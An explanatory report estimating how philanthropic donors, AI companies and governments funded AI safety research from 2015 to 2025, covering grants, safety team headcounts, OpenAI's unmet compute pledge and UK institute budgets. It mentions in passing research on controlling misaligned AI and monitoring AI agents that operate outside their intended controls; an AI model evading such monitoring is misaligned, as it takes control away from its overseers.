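# Who paid for AI safety research: donors, companies and governments, 2015–2025

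## What counts as AI safety spending, and the years when donors paid for most of it

AI safety is work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including the loss of human control over AI systems. Much of it is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In 2014 two small institutes did nearly all of this work, and donors paid for most of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, studied the mathematics of reliable AI agents. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. AI developers then began to hire their own safety researchers, and from 2023 governments set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and do or fund research on their risks.

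People in the field often say that company spending has since come to dominate. Checking that claim requires knowing what each total includes, because every total is an estimate built from grant databases, published budgets and guesses about salaries. Philanthropic spending here means gifts and grants from individuals, foundations and donor funds that expect no financial return. The estimates mostly leave out research on fairness, privacy and the effects of AI on jobs.

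### What a total includes

The organisation that pays for research is often not the one that does it. In July 2015 FHI and a similar centre at Cambridge won a £1m grant (University of Oxford, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015). The money came from the entrepreneur Elon Musk and from Open Philanthropy, the largest donor organisation in AI safety. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. The grant passed through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, and the two universities employed the researchers. A tally by employer would therefore count the £1m as academic spending, while a tally by payer would count it as philanthropy. Adding up the budgets of the donors, the institute and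 the universities would count it three times. Donors' money has reached companies too, most notably in Open Philanthropy's $30m grant to OpenAI in 2017. The claim about companies concerns who pays, so testing it requires a tally by payer.

The amount committed in a year can also differ widely from the amount spent. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave MIRI digital tokens, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), it could spend at most $2.5m of the gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6m only from 2025. The gift therefore adds $15.6m to the 2021 total if counted by commitment, but at most $2.5m if counted by spending. Some commitments are also partly conditional. Open Philanthropy once announced awards to FHI of up to £13.4m over three years, of which it had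 committed about $12.25m, with the rest depending on whether FHI managed to hire.

Estimates of AI safety spending differ most because of what they count as AI safety. A narrow count includes only groups that say they work on risks from advanced AI. A broad count includes all research on subjects such as robustness (keeping a system reliable in unfamiliar conditions) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), whatever the researchers' motives. The choice greatly affects estimates of university spending. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of donors and other funders last updated in January 2025, gives a range of $220,000 to $64m a year for academic work that the field's usual donors did not pay for, and settles on about $1m.

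The figures that follow use the narrow count. There is a reasonable case for the broad one, because universities do so much work on neighbouring subjects that even a steep discount for relevance leaves a large sum. But nobody has a good way to set the discount, and the survey's author thought that donors already paid for most of the academic groups that work on AI safety by name. The broad count also makes donors' share look smaller, since government grants fund much university research.

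### Farquhar's estimate for 2014 to 2017

Seb Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a Centre for Effective Altruism blog post, estimated annual spending for the period when the field began to grow. The table gives his main estimates in millions of dollars. The columns for companies, nonprofits and universities cover technical research only. "Strategy" means research on how AI might develop and what governments and others should do about it. The totals for 2016 and 2017 also include ethics, outreach and training in reasoning.

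| Year | Companies | Nonprofits | Universities | Strategy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.75 |
| 2015 | 0.70 | 1.65 | 0 | 0.93 | 3.28 |
| 2016 | 1.60 | 1.84 | 1.22 | 1.50 | 6.56 |
| 2017 (forecast) | 2.10 | 2.08 | 1.48 | 2.14 | 10.5 |

Nearly all of the $1.75m in 2014 went through MIRI and FHI. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some explicit programme on AI safety, though most were tiny. The 2017 total is the least reliable number in the table. Farquhar's breakdown adds up to only $9.09m, because the line for training in reasoning was still blank. Later summaries sometimes give this incomplete sum, rounded to $9m, as the 2017 estimate. Elsewhere in the post, Farquhar tentatively put the missing line at about $1m, which accounts for most of the difference between the breakdown and the total.

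Farquhar included organisations that worked explicitly to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) from machines much more intelligent than people. For organisations that also did other work, Farquhar estimated the share to count from their lists of projects. Farquhar tried to count money in the year the work took place. For the grants that the Future of Life Institute awarded in 2015, this meant assuming that researchers spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. The institute also paid for the project behind the estimate, though the figures do not obviously make it look better.

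The company figures rest on much less evidence. No company published what it spent on safety, so Farquhar talked to some of the researchers and to people who knew them, and guessed how much of their time went on AI safety. Farquhar then multiplied the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) by $300,000 a year to cover salary, overheads and computing. An FTE is one person's full-time work, or several people's part-time work that adds up to it. The $1.60m estimate for 2016 implies a little over five FTEs across all companies. Farquhar thought that the AI company Google DeepMind had three or four at the end of that year, most of them newly arrived, and that OpenAI and the research group Google Brain had between 0.5 and 1.5. If most of DeepMind's researchers joined in the last weeks of 2016, five FTEs for the year looks high.

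On these figures, companies paid for between a fifth and a quarter of the field in each year from 2015 to 2017. Their share of technical research alone was larger, at about 30% in 2015 and 37% in the 2017 forecast, slightly more than the nonprofits' share that year. These shares depend on the assumed cost per head. At $600,000, which is closer to what later estimates use for the best-paying companies, the cost of the same five people would have been 39% of the 2016 total instead of 24%.

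A change of employer can have the same effect. Suppose a researcher living on a $30,000 grant at a nonprofit takes a job at OpenAI, where Farquhar's method counts everyone at $300,000. Total spending on AI safety rises by $270,000 and the companies' share goes up, though the same person is doing the same work. Farquhar gave a similar example, with a roughly tenfold jump, and several important researchers did leave MIRI, FHI and the Future of Life Institute for DeepMind and OpenAI around 2016. He allowed that a researcher might be worth ten times as much inside DeepMind as outside it. The tenfold jump also applies only to someone on very little money. MIRI's 2016 budget of $1.75m, divided among its seven research fellows, comes to $250,000 each including support staff and rent, so a move from there would have changed the total far less. Still, a rise in the companies' share of the dollars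 is weak evidence that they do more of the research, unless the number of researchers rises with it.

Donors probably paid for more than half of the field's work in these years, but governments were already funding some of it through universities. FHI spent about £1m a year, mostly from academic grants, according to Open Philanthropy (2017), which listed the European Research Council, a public body, among FHI's funders.

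### The first donors and their reasons

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* names the investor Peter Thiel and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as the field's main funders before 2013. The sums were small. Even in 2015, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* found only five organisations working on the problem. MIRI and FHI had about $1m a year each, and the other three were too new to have a budget on record.

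Musk's gift changed the scale of AI safety funding. In January 2015, shortly after a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico, he promised the Future of Life Institute $10m for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute offered about $6m of it in an open competition and received some 300 applications requesting nearly $100m in total. Musk's terms allowed $2m a year for three years, so funding one-year or two-year projects would have left some of the later money unspent. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes how the funder added $1,186,000, which let the institute support shorter projects and every proposal that the reviewers had judged strongest. The institute funded 37 projects. A few of them, on autonomous weapons and the economic effects of AI, fall outside AI safety as most later estimates define it.

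Applicants requested sixteen dollars for every dollar on offer, but Open Philanthropy, which read the first-round proposals, found notably fewer very strong ones than the institute's summary had led it to expect. It did like their general standard. It joined in funding the grants mainly because no earlier competition had set out to pay mainstream academics for AI safety research, and it did not want capable people to apply, fail and lose interest in the subject.

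Open Philanthropy applied the same reasoning to its grants over the next few years. In 2016 it gave the University of California, Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. Open Philanthropy argued that philanthropists had often funded new academic centres when building up other fields, and that a centre at a leading university would make the subject respectable and easier to enter. It knew of no one else likely to provide substantial money soon. It also forecast a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2m a year and have a reasonably good reputation. It later renewed the grant with $11,955,246 over another five years.

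MIRI was a harder case. Open Philanthropy asked technical advisers and outside academics to review the institute's recent work, and most doubted that it would do much to make AI safer. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. It reasoned that the reviewers could be wrong, since hardly anyone had thought about the problem for as long as MIRI had, and that ordinary research funders would not support MIRI if Open Philanthropy didn't. A year later it gave $3.75m over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. It explained that one highly regarded machine learning researcher had since reviewed a piece of MIRI's work very favourably, though most of its advisers remained sceptical. It gave about $7.7m more in 2020.

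FHI received £1,620,452 (just under $2m) in March 2017. Part of that was for biosecurity, and £1m went into reserves so that FHI could promise people jobs before its next academic grant came through. That £1m counts in full as committed but may not count as spent for years.

Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, made the general case for philanthropic funding in a 2016 post also titled *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He put the chance of AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution at 10% or more within 20 years. AI had plenty of corporate and academic money, he wrote, but little of it went to reducing the risks, and he knew of no private funder besides Musk on a similar scale. His staff had recently interviewed 25 AI researchers, most of whom had given the risks little time. He thought philanthropy was well suited to supporting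 people and institutions patiently while a field grew up around them, even if their early research led nowhere. He thought the constraint was a shortage of groups ready to absorb a large grant, not a shortage of money, and expected the work to take a larger share of his senior staff's time than of Open Philanthropy's funds that year.

Karnofsky listed several ways this could turn out to be a mistake. One was that well-funded AI companies, which had said they cared about the risks, might do all the useful work themselves and make the donors' efforts unnecessary.

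Nine years later, Berger and Oehlsen gave much the same account of the early period in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. They wrote that few philanthropists were involved and nobody knew which policies would help, so Open Philanthropy paid for academic research, new institutions and training, and funded many grantees who disagreed with one another. This is the organisation's account of its own history, but the grant pages from the time support it.

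### Cryptocurrency, FTX and the totals for 2023

Estimates for the years after Farquhar's are patchier. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites two. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that the effective altruism community, to which most of these donors had ties, spent about $40m in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a range of $10m to $50m for 2020. In 2019 Open Philanthropy granted $55m over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies AI along with other security questions. That is $11m a year, more than Farquhar had forecast for the whole field in 2017, though it is debatable how much of it counts as AI safety spending.

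In 2021 a good deal of new money came from cryptocurrency. Besides the anonymous gift of $15.6m, MIRI received $4,378,159 from Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum. In the same year Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute about $665m, roughly twice what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety in total by the end of 2024. The survey reasonably excludes this gift from its yearly totals, because the Future of Life Institute keeps part of it as an endowment. Including it in a count by commitment would make 2021 by far the largest year for donors in this period, but would show very little about how much research was done.

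Tallinn's giving also rose with the price of Ethereum, to between $15m and $20m in 2021, much of it for AI safety. Most of it went through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had begun making grants in 2019. The fund's recommenders each state how much they think additional money would be worth to each applicant, and software uses those judgements to simulate many ways of delegating the choice. The fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists the Future of Life Institute as a funder alongside Tallinn, so the same dollar can appear in two grantmakers' accounts.

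The collapse of the FTX Future Fund showed how fragile donor funding could be. The fund, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022. It had given about $20m to AI safety projects by the end of June and about $32m by August, and for a few months it was one of the largest donors in the field. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and the fund closed. Recipients had to return many of the grants made in the three months before the filing. The $32m figure may be too high, because nobody has established how many of its earlier promises the fund kept.

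The older donors were still funding AI safety in 2023, when Open Philanthropy gave about $46m and the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30m, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. They served somewhat different recipients, with a median AI safety grant across all years of $257,000 at Open Philanthropy and $100,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund gave about $4.3m in 2023, typically in grants of around $25,000 to individuals and small groups. It received $3.1m from Open Philanthropy that year, so most of its total may already be counted in Open Philanthropy's.

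Two donors thus accounted for about $76m in 2023, more than eleven times what Farquhar found for the whole field in 2016. The comparison is rough, because the 2023 figures count grants in the year donors made them, while Farquhar tried to count money as people used it. It is clearer that most of the donors' money came from two fortunes, that of Moskovitz and Tuna and that of Tallinn. By this count, donors also still gave much more than companies spent, since the same survey put the cost of safety teams at four AI companies at about $32m a year.

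## Safety teams inside the AI companies

The $32m figure for company spending in 2023 is a guess at the size of four teams multiplied by a guess at the cost per person. AI companies do not usually publish their safety budgets, so outsiders have had to rely on company websites and occasional remarks by employees.

### What in-house spending includes

A company with a safety team pays for salaries, overheads such as payroll taxes and office space, and computing power. The computing cost is the hardest for outsiders to estimate, because a company that trains large models already owns or rents the chips and may not record safety researchers' use of them as a safety expense.

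Some work also serves both safety and sales. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) lists the method among current techniques for aligning AI. Developers also use it to turn a raw language model into a chatbot that follows instructions and that customers will pay for. A commenter on *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* suspected that companies fund such research partly because a model needs some steering to be useful. Counting everyone who does this work would make companies' safety spending look very large, but excluding them all would leave out a method that the overview credits as a company contribution to AI safety.

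Google DeepMind's safety researchers have come to see work on current models as more relevant to future risks. In 2024 they left colleagues who worked on the safety of current products out of their team's headcount, and one of them explained that most such work had little to do with misalignment. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote that the team used to avoid the day-to-day priorities of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, because these took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. They now think today's models probably resemble the systems that will speed up AI research, so progress in aligning today's models has a good chance of carrying over to those systems. If they are right, a count that leaves out product safety misses more of the relevant work than it did in 2024.

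### The teams from 2016 to 2025

Farquhar estimated in 2017 that DeepMind had three or four safety staff at the end of 2016. By 2024 he worked there, and he and his colleagues Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan wrote *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, an account of the team's work. The team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. When a reader asked how large it was, one of the authors replied that any figure between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on who was counted. At those growth rates, the team had about 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023.

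At the end of 2016, OpenAI was a nonprofit funded by donations, with at most one or two people working on safety. Farquhar seems to have counted it as a company, so a count based on who paid would give companies a slightly smaller share in those years than his table suggests.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a general support grant to OpenAI of $10m a year for three years. As part of the deal, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work jointly with one other board member. The $30m total was eight times the three-year grant Open Philanthropy gave MIRI that year. According to Good Ventures, most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI research in general. OpenAI's safety staff at the end of 2016 would have cost between $150,000 and $450,000 a year at Farquhar's figure of $300,000 per person, less than a twentieth of each year's instalment.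 Counting the whole instalment as AI safety spending would roughly double Farquhar's total for 2017.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit of its $30m grant to OpenAI to come from the partnership, especially from a say in how OpenAI approached safety, and did not claim to be buying $30m worth of research. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, cited this reasoning to rebut a reader who thought Open Philanthropy simply wanted to spend $30m on AI and could find no one else able to use that much.

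Later critics objected that the grant had helped to build a leading AI developer. One contributor to the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, who had reviewed messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. The contributor thought it more likely that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner, and so raised its next round and created its for-profit company before 2019. Another participant wondered whether OpenAI would have lasted long enough to get its $1bn from Microsoft. The grant is better described as philanthropic spending on influence over an AI developer than as spending on safety research. Once OpenAI had a for-profit arm, investors could pay for the same research that donors had funded, which raises the total for company spending without adding any research.

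Anthropic was a commercial company from the start. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, including Dario Amodei, who had been vice president of research, and Daniela Amodei, who had been vice president of safety and policy, according to the investment research firm Contrary Research. Some of its first investors were also the field's main donors. Tallinn led the first funding round, which raised $124m in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, led a second round of $580m in 2022, while the FTX Future Fund was making grants to AI safety nonprofits.

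These investors received shares, so their money was not philanthropy, even if concern about AI risk was partly why they invested. The two rounds raised $704m, while the highest estimate for Anthropic's safety team in 2023 is $32m a year, so most of the money was not safety spending either. Someone who believes that a careful company at the frontier makes AI safer could reasonably want to count more of it, but they would then also have to count the cost of training Anthropic's commercial models, and the total would no longer measure safety research.

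Anthropic's team also grew partly by hiring from OpenAI. In 2024 it hired Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's best-known safety team, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Fortune (2024) named seven other researchers who had left OpenAI by that August, and Fortune later reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months. Moves between companies don't add to the companies' total spending on safety research, except perhaps by raising salaries.

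### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Leike's team, Superalignment, which he led with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team was set up to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on vast amounts of computing power, so its prospects depended heavily on how many chips it could use. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to the problem, to be used over four years.

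OpenAI's promise of 20% covered only the computing power it had secured by July 2023, not what it would buy later. If the company's supply doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 2.5% of the total by 2026. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the final year.

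Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. It had an ordinary share of the company's computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but management routinely refused. The team published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

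In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned. OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left, and reassigned them within the company.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. The sources agreed on the main point, though, and Leike wrote publicly when he left that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". They disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it became worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, briefly dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. One said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

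OpenAI could still have kept its promise in May 2024, because it had pledged the computing to the problem rather than to one team, expected many teams to contribute, and had three years left. But it had called Superalignment its chief research bet, then refused the team's requests and closed the team within a year. That makes it hard to believe that OpenAI planned to deliver the computing later.

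OpenAI described the change as a reorganisation and moved the researchers into its wider research division. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, promised more emphasis on testing models under development. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the arrangement but thought critics had good reason to doubt that it would give safety enough priority. The change also made safety spending harder to estimate, because alignment researchers in a general research group cost as much as before but no longer belong to a team that outsiders can count.

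### Testing the claim that companies dominate

Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reaches its $32m estimate by multiplying the number of people on each company's safety team by the median salary, and then by about two to cover other costs. Taxes, insurance and pensions add about 30% to a salary, and office space, travel and computing add more. The multiplier of two is a rule of thumb that falls between the ratios of total expenses to wages at two AI safety nonprofits, MIRI (1.6) and Redwood Research (3.3).

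McAleese returned to the subject in September 2025 with *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which counts people instead of money. The table shows both sets of figures. Conjecture, a startup with $25m of venture capital, worked on alignment from its founding in 2022.

| Company | Safety team, 2023 | Cost per person, 2023 | Cost per year, 2023 | Technical safety FTEs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
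| Google DeepMind | 5–20 | $400,000 | $1.6m–15m | 30 |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $600,000 | $2.9m–20m | 15 |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $600,000 | $6.2m–32m | 40 |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $300,000 | $1.2m–5.5m | 10 |
| Meta | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate | 5 |

McAleese's range for the 2023 total is $19m to $54m. This is narrower than the range from adding up the low and high ends of the rows, because the four guesses are unlikely to be all too high or all too low. Even the top of the range is well below the $76m that the two largest donors gave that year.

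The gap could have been smaller. Late in 2023, companies also announced $20m in grants for outside researchers, half from OpenAI and half through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Using Redwood's ratio of 3.3 instead of two would raise the cost of the teams to about $53m. Adding the grants would bring the companies' total to $73m, almost as much as the two donors' total. Some of the donors' money paid for policy research, forecasting and training, so the companies may have matched or exceeded them on technical research alone. But that result depends on several assumptions that favour the companies, and even then it doesn't show that they dominated funding in 2023.

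The companies look even smaller in the 2025 headcount, where Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together have 90 of 604 technical FTEs, or 15%. McAleese lists about 500 more people in policy, governance and advocacy, including ten at OpenAI and ten at Google DeepMind. That list has no entry for Anthropic.

Safety researchers at companies cost more than those elsewhere, so the companies' share of the money must be higher than their 15% share of the people. At the 2023 costs per head, and assuming that Meta pays what OpenAI does, the 90 researchers at companies would cost about $48m a year. If the other 514 cost $250,000 each, which is what MIRI spent per research fellow in 2016, they would cost about $129m in total, and the companies' share would be a little over a quarter. The companies' share would be half if their safety researchers cost about $1.4m each, or if there were about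 240 of them, and either is plausible.

Spending on computing could explain most of the gap by itself. McAleese thought his 2023 figure was probably too low because companies like OpenAI must spend much more on computing than nonprofits do. His method falls roughly $0.9m per person short of $1.4m. At $2 an hour per chip, that difference would rent about 50 chips all year for each researcher, which does not seem extravagant for a company that trains large models. Superalignment, a prominent team, failed to get the chips it wanted, which is a reason for caution. But a team can have fewer chips than it wants and still use more than any nonprofit could afford.

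The headcounts for the companies also look low. McAleese found organisations using an AI research tool and estimated their staff from their websites. His figure of 30 for Google DeepMind is the bottom of the range the team gave a year earlier, when it was growing by more than a third a year. Using 50 instead would raise the four companies' share of technical FTEs to about 18%. The count probably misses even more people outside the named teams. McAleese agreed with commenters that he had really measured how many people work at AI safety organisations, and that someone who splits their time between alignment and other work on language models would not be counted.

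But the same omission affects universities, where it weakens the claim about companies. In a comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI wrote that the centre had about 18 technical FTEs, not the ten listed, and that several Chinese groups were missing. The researcher also knew of academics who worked almost entirely on AI safety without calling it that. Adding such people would lower the companies' share of researchers, but it would lower their share of the money by less, because academics cost less. It would not necessarily raise the donors' share, since governments pay many of these academics.

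Company publications since then suggest that headcounts of named teams are becoming less informative. Shah and Farquhar give no figure for their team in 2026 but describe how work on severe risks has spread beyond it. In 2024 the safety team did much of the work on Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the protections the company expects to need as its models gain dangerous abilities. By July 2026 "a huge number of teams across Google" shared that work. The safety team had also helped build tools for detecting misuse into Gemini and worked with Google's security staff on systems that monitor AI agents inside the company. A count of 30 or 50 people leaves out most of this effort, but including everyone involved would also count a good deal of ordinary security and product engineering.

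Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing played down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, so as to sound as much as possible like a normal company. A prospectus is written for investors, so it is weak evidence of how much or how little a company spends on safety. Anthropic's finances do show how much the scale of funding has changed. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17bn, and 1% of that would be $170m, more than twice what the two largest donors gave in the whole of 2023.

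## Government AI safety institutes

Governments publish more about their spending on AI safety than companies do, but their announcements can be hard to interpret. In April 2023 the British government promised £100m for a taskforce that later became the first AI safety institute. The government didn't say how long the money had to last, so it is unclear whether the annual amount was more than the largest donor gave in a year.

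### What an institute does and how its money works

The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and often tests models before their release. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four subjects for the institute's early tests: whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or acquire a weapon, how it might harm society (for example through bias), how well its safeguards worked, and whether it had abilities that could lead to loss of human control. The institute is not a regulator. It does not certify models as safe or decide whether companies may release them, and it relies on companies to give it access.

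The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that the state needed its own testers because outsiders could not verify the tests that companies ran on their own models. It added that only governments could run tests related to national security. These tests require very sensitive knowledge that donors could not have bought.

An institute's budget comes from taxpayers through a government department, and ministers can change it. A grant usually pays another organisation to do agreed work, while a company's safety budget depends on its revenue and investors. The published figures for the institute are plans, which are less binding than a signed grant and don't show what it spent. DSIT (2025) described its research budgets to 2030 as a guide that might not match actual spending, because it could move money between years or away from programmes that underspent.

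### The £100m of 2023

The UK government's initial £100 million was for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large AI systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that can do many tasks. In *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, ministers called the money "initial start-up funding" and said it would go on infrastructure and public service procurement. They wanted the taskforce to make these models safe and reliable, but also to spread their use and give Britain its own capabilities.

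In November 2023 the government turned the taskforce, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce, into the AI Safety Institute. The institute kept the safety research and testing. The work on using AI in public services and strengthening British capabilities stayed elsewhere in DSIT, so some of the £100m may have paid for work other than AI safety.

In April 2023, £100m was worth about $124.5m, according to Coinspeaker's *Britain Unveils £100M Funding for Taskforce to Help Build AI* (2023). The table compares that sum, spread evenly over different periods, with the roughly $46m that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023.

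| Years covered | Amount per year | Relative to Open Philanthropy's 2023 giving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $124.5m | 2.7 times |
| 2 | $62m | 1.4 times |
| 3 | $41.5m | 0.9 times |
| 5 | $25m | about half |

The British government spent more per year than Open Philanthropy if its £100m covered less than about two years and eight months. It would have had to spend the money in under 20 months to exceed the two largest donors combined.

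The £100m probably covered two years. In November 2023 DSIT promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. The taskforce must therefore already have had a budget for 2024–25, probably from the £100m. Split evenly, that is £50m ($62m) a year, well above Open Philanthropy's giving in 2023 but slightly below the $63.6m it gave in 2024, according to a later tally.

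The taskforce probably spent less of the £100m in its first year, because it had to hire a team first. If it had about £66m for 2024–25, which is what the institute received the following year, that left £34m (about $42m) for 2023–24, a little less than Open Philanthropy gave in 2023. These figures are guesses, but if they are roughly right, the £100m put the British government about level with the largest donor.

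### Later British budgets

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Most estimates of AI safety spending leave out work on fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute still lists alignment among its research areas, along with controlling AI systems that are somewhat misaligned.

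The institute's budget was £66m in 2025–26. In June 2025 the government's Spending Review gave it £240m, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT's plans, published that October, spread the money over four years from 2026–27, at £60m a year. This was a 9% cut from 2025–26 before inflation, though DSIT described it as enough to maintain current operations.

A year later, the government changed course and promised the institute an additional £120m, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* put this at $161m. As in 2023, the announcement didn't specify the period the money would cover. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise the institute's budget to £100m a year, or about $134m. If the institute received it all in one year,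 that year's budget would be £180m.

*Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the £120m was part of a package of more than £700m for AI safety and British technology firms. Much of the rest went to cyber defence, biosecurity and investment in companies. One item that fits the narrow count of AI safety well is a new £40m National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls.

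### Staff, computing and outside research

The institute's description of its resources doesn't divide the £66m total between staff, computing and grants. DSIT (2026) reported that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had grown to just over 100 technical staff. The total is therefore about £660,000 per technical employee, or nearly $890,000 at the October 2026 exchange rate. That is more than three times what MIRI spent per research fellow in 2016, and far more than a civil service salary, so much of the budget must pay for other things, such as policy and operations staff, computing, contractors and grants.

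The institute also has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5bn, which serves other researchers too. The institute's own budget may not cover this computing power. Counting the whole programme as AI safety spending would greatly overstate the total, but leaving it out understates what the institute's research costs. Estimates of company spending have the same problem when safety research shares chips with other work.

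Its grants to outside researchers are easier to trace. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* announced up to £8.5m in May 2024 for research on how society can adapt to AI. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* put the first round at £4m for about 20 projects, or £200,000 each. A £5m Challenge Fund followed after the change of name, with grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Its subjects include ways for people to monitor AI systems that act on their own. The two funds total £13.5m, about a fifth of one year's budget, though recipients may spend the money over more than one year.

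McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists the institute with 50 full-time-equivalent technical staff and 25 in governance. Even at 50, its technical team is the largest on the list. If the institute already had 100 technical staff when McAleese counted, it had more than the 90 he gives for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta combined. But his company figures also look low, and not everyone with a technical job does research.

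### The United States and other countries

The US Department of Commerce set up its own AI safety institute soon after the British one, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress allowed it up to $10m for the 2024 financial year, less than a quarter of what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety research in 2023. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. McAleese lists it with ten full-time-equivalent staff, all in governance, but this count may miss technical staff elsewhere in the agency.

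The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, put more money into outside research on AI safety. It announced $10m for 2023 and $10m for 2024, of which $15m came from the government and $5m from Open Philanthropy. The programme invited work on robustness, interpretability and the detection of unexpected situations. Universities and nonprofits could apply if they were in the United States.

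Canada launched an institute in November 2024 and promised C$50m over five years, or about US$7m a year. The European Union's AI Office has more people, with the equivalent of 50 full-time governance staff on McAleese's list, but it enforces the EU's AI law, so much of its budget pays for regulation.

The British institute had much more money than its North American counterparts. Its £66m was worth nearly $90m, while the American institute, the public part of the NSF programme and the Canadian institute together come to about $25m a year.

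### The Alignment Project

The British institute's largest grant fund, the Alignment Project, combines public money with money from companies and donors. The UK government launched it in July 2025, offering grants of up to £1m, along with up to £5m in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* (2025) put the overall budget at more than £15m and the smallest grant at £50,000. Universities, start-ups, nonprofits and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply. The fund sought people from fields such as cryptography, complexity theory and cognitive science, many of whom had never worked on alignment.

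Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist and now head of the organisation Resolution, said the project brought together governments, industry, philanthropists and venture capital, as Greenberg reported for the news site Digit. Its backers at launch included the Canadian institute, Anthropic and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. In February 2026 OpenAI added $7.5m (about £5.6m), bringing the fund to about £27m.

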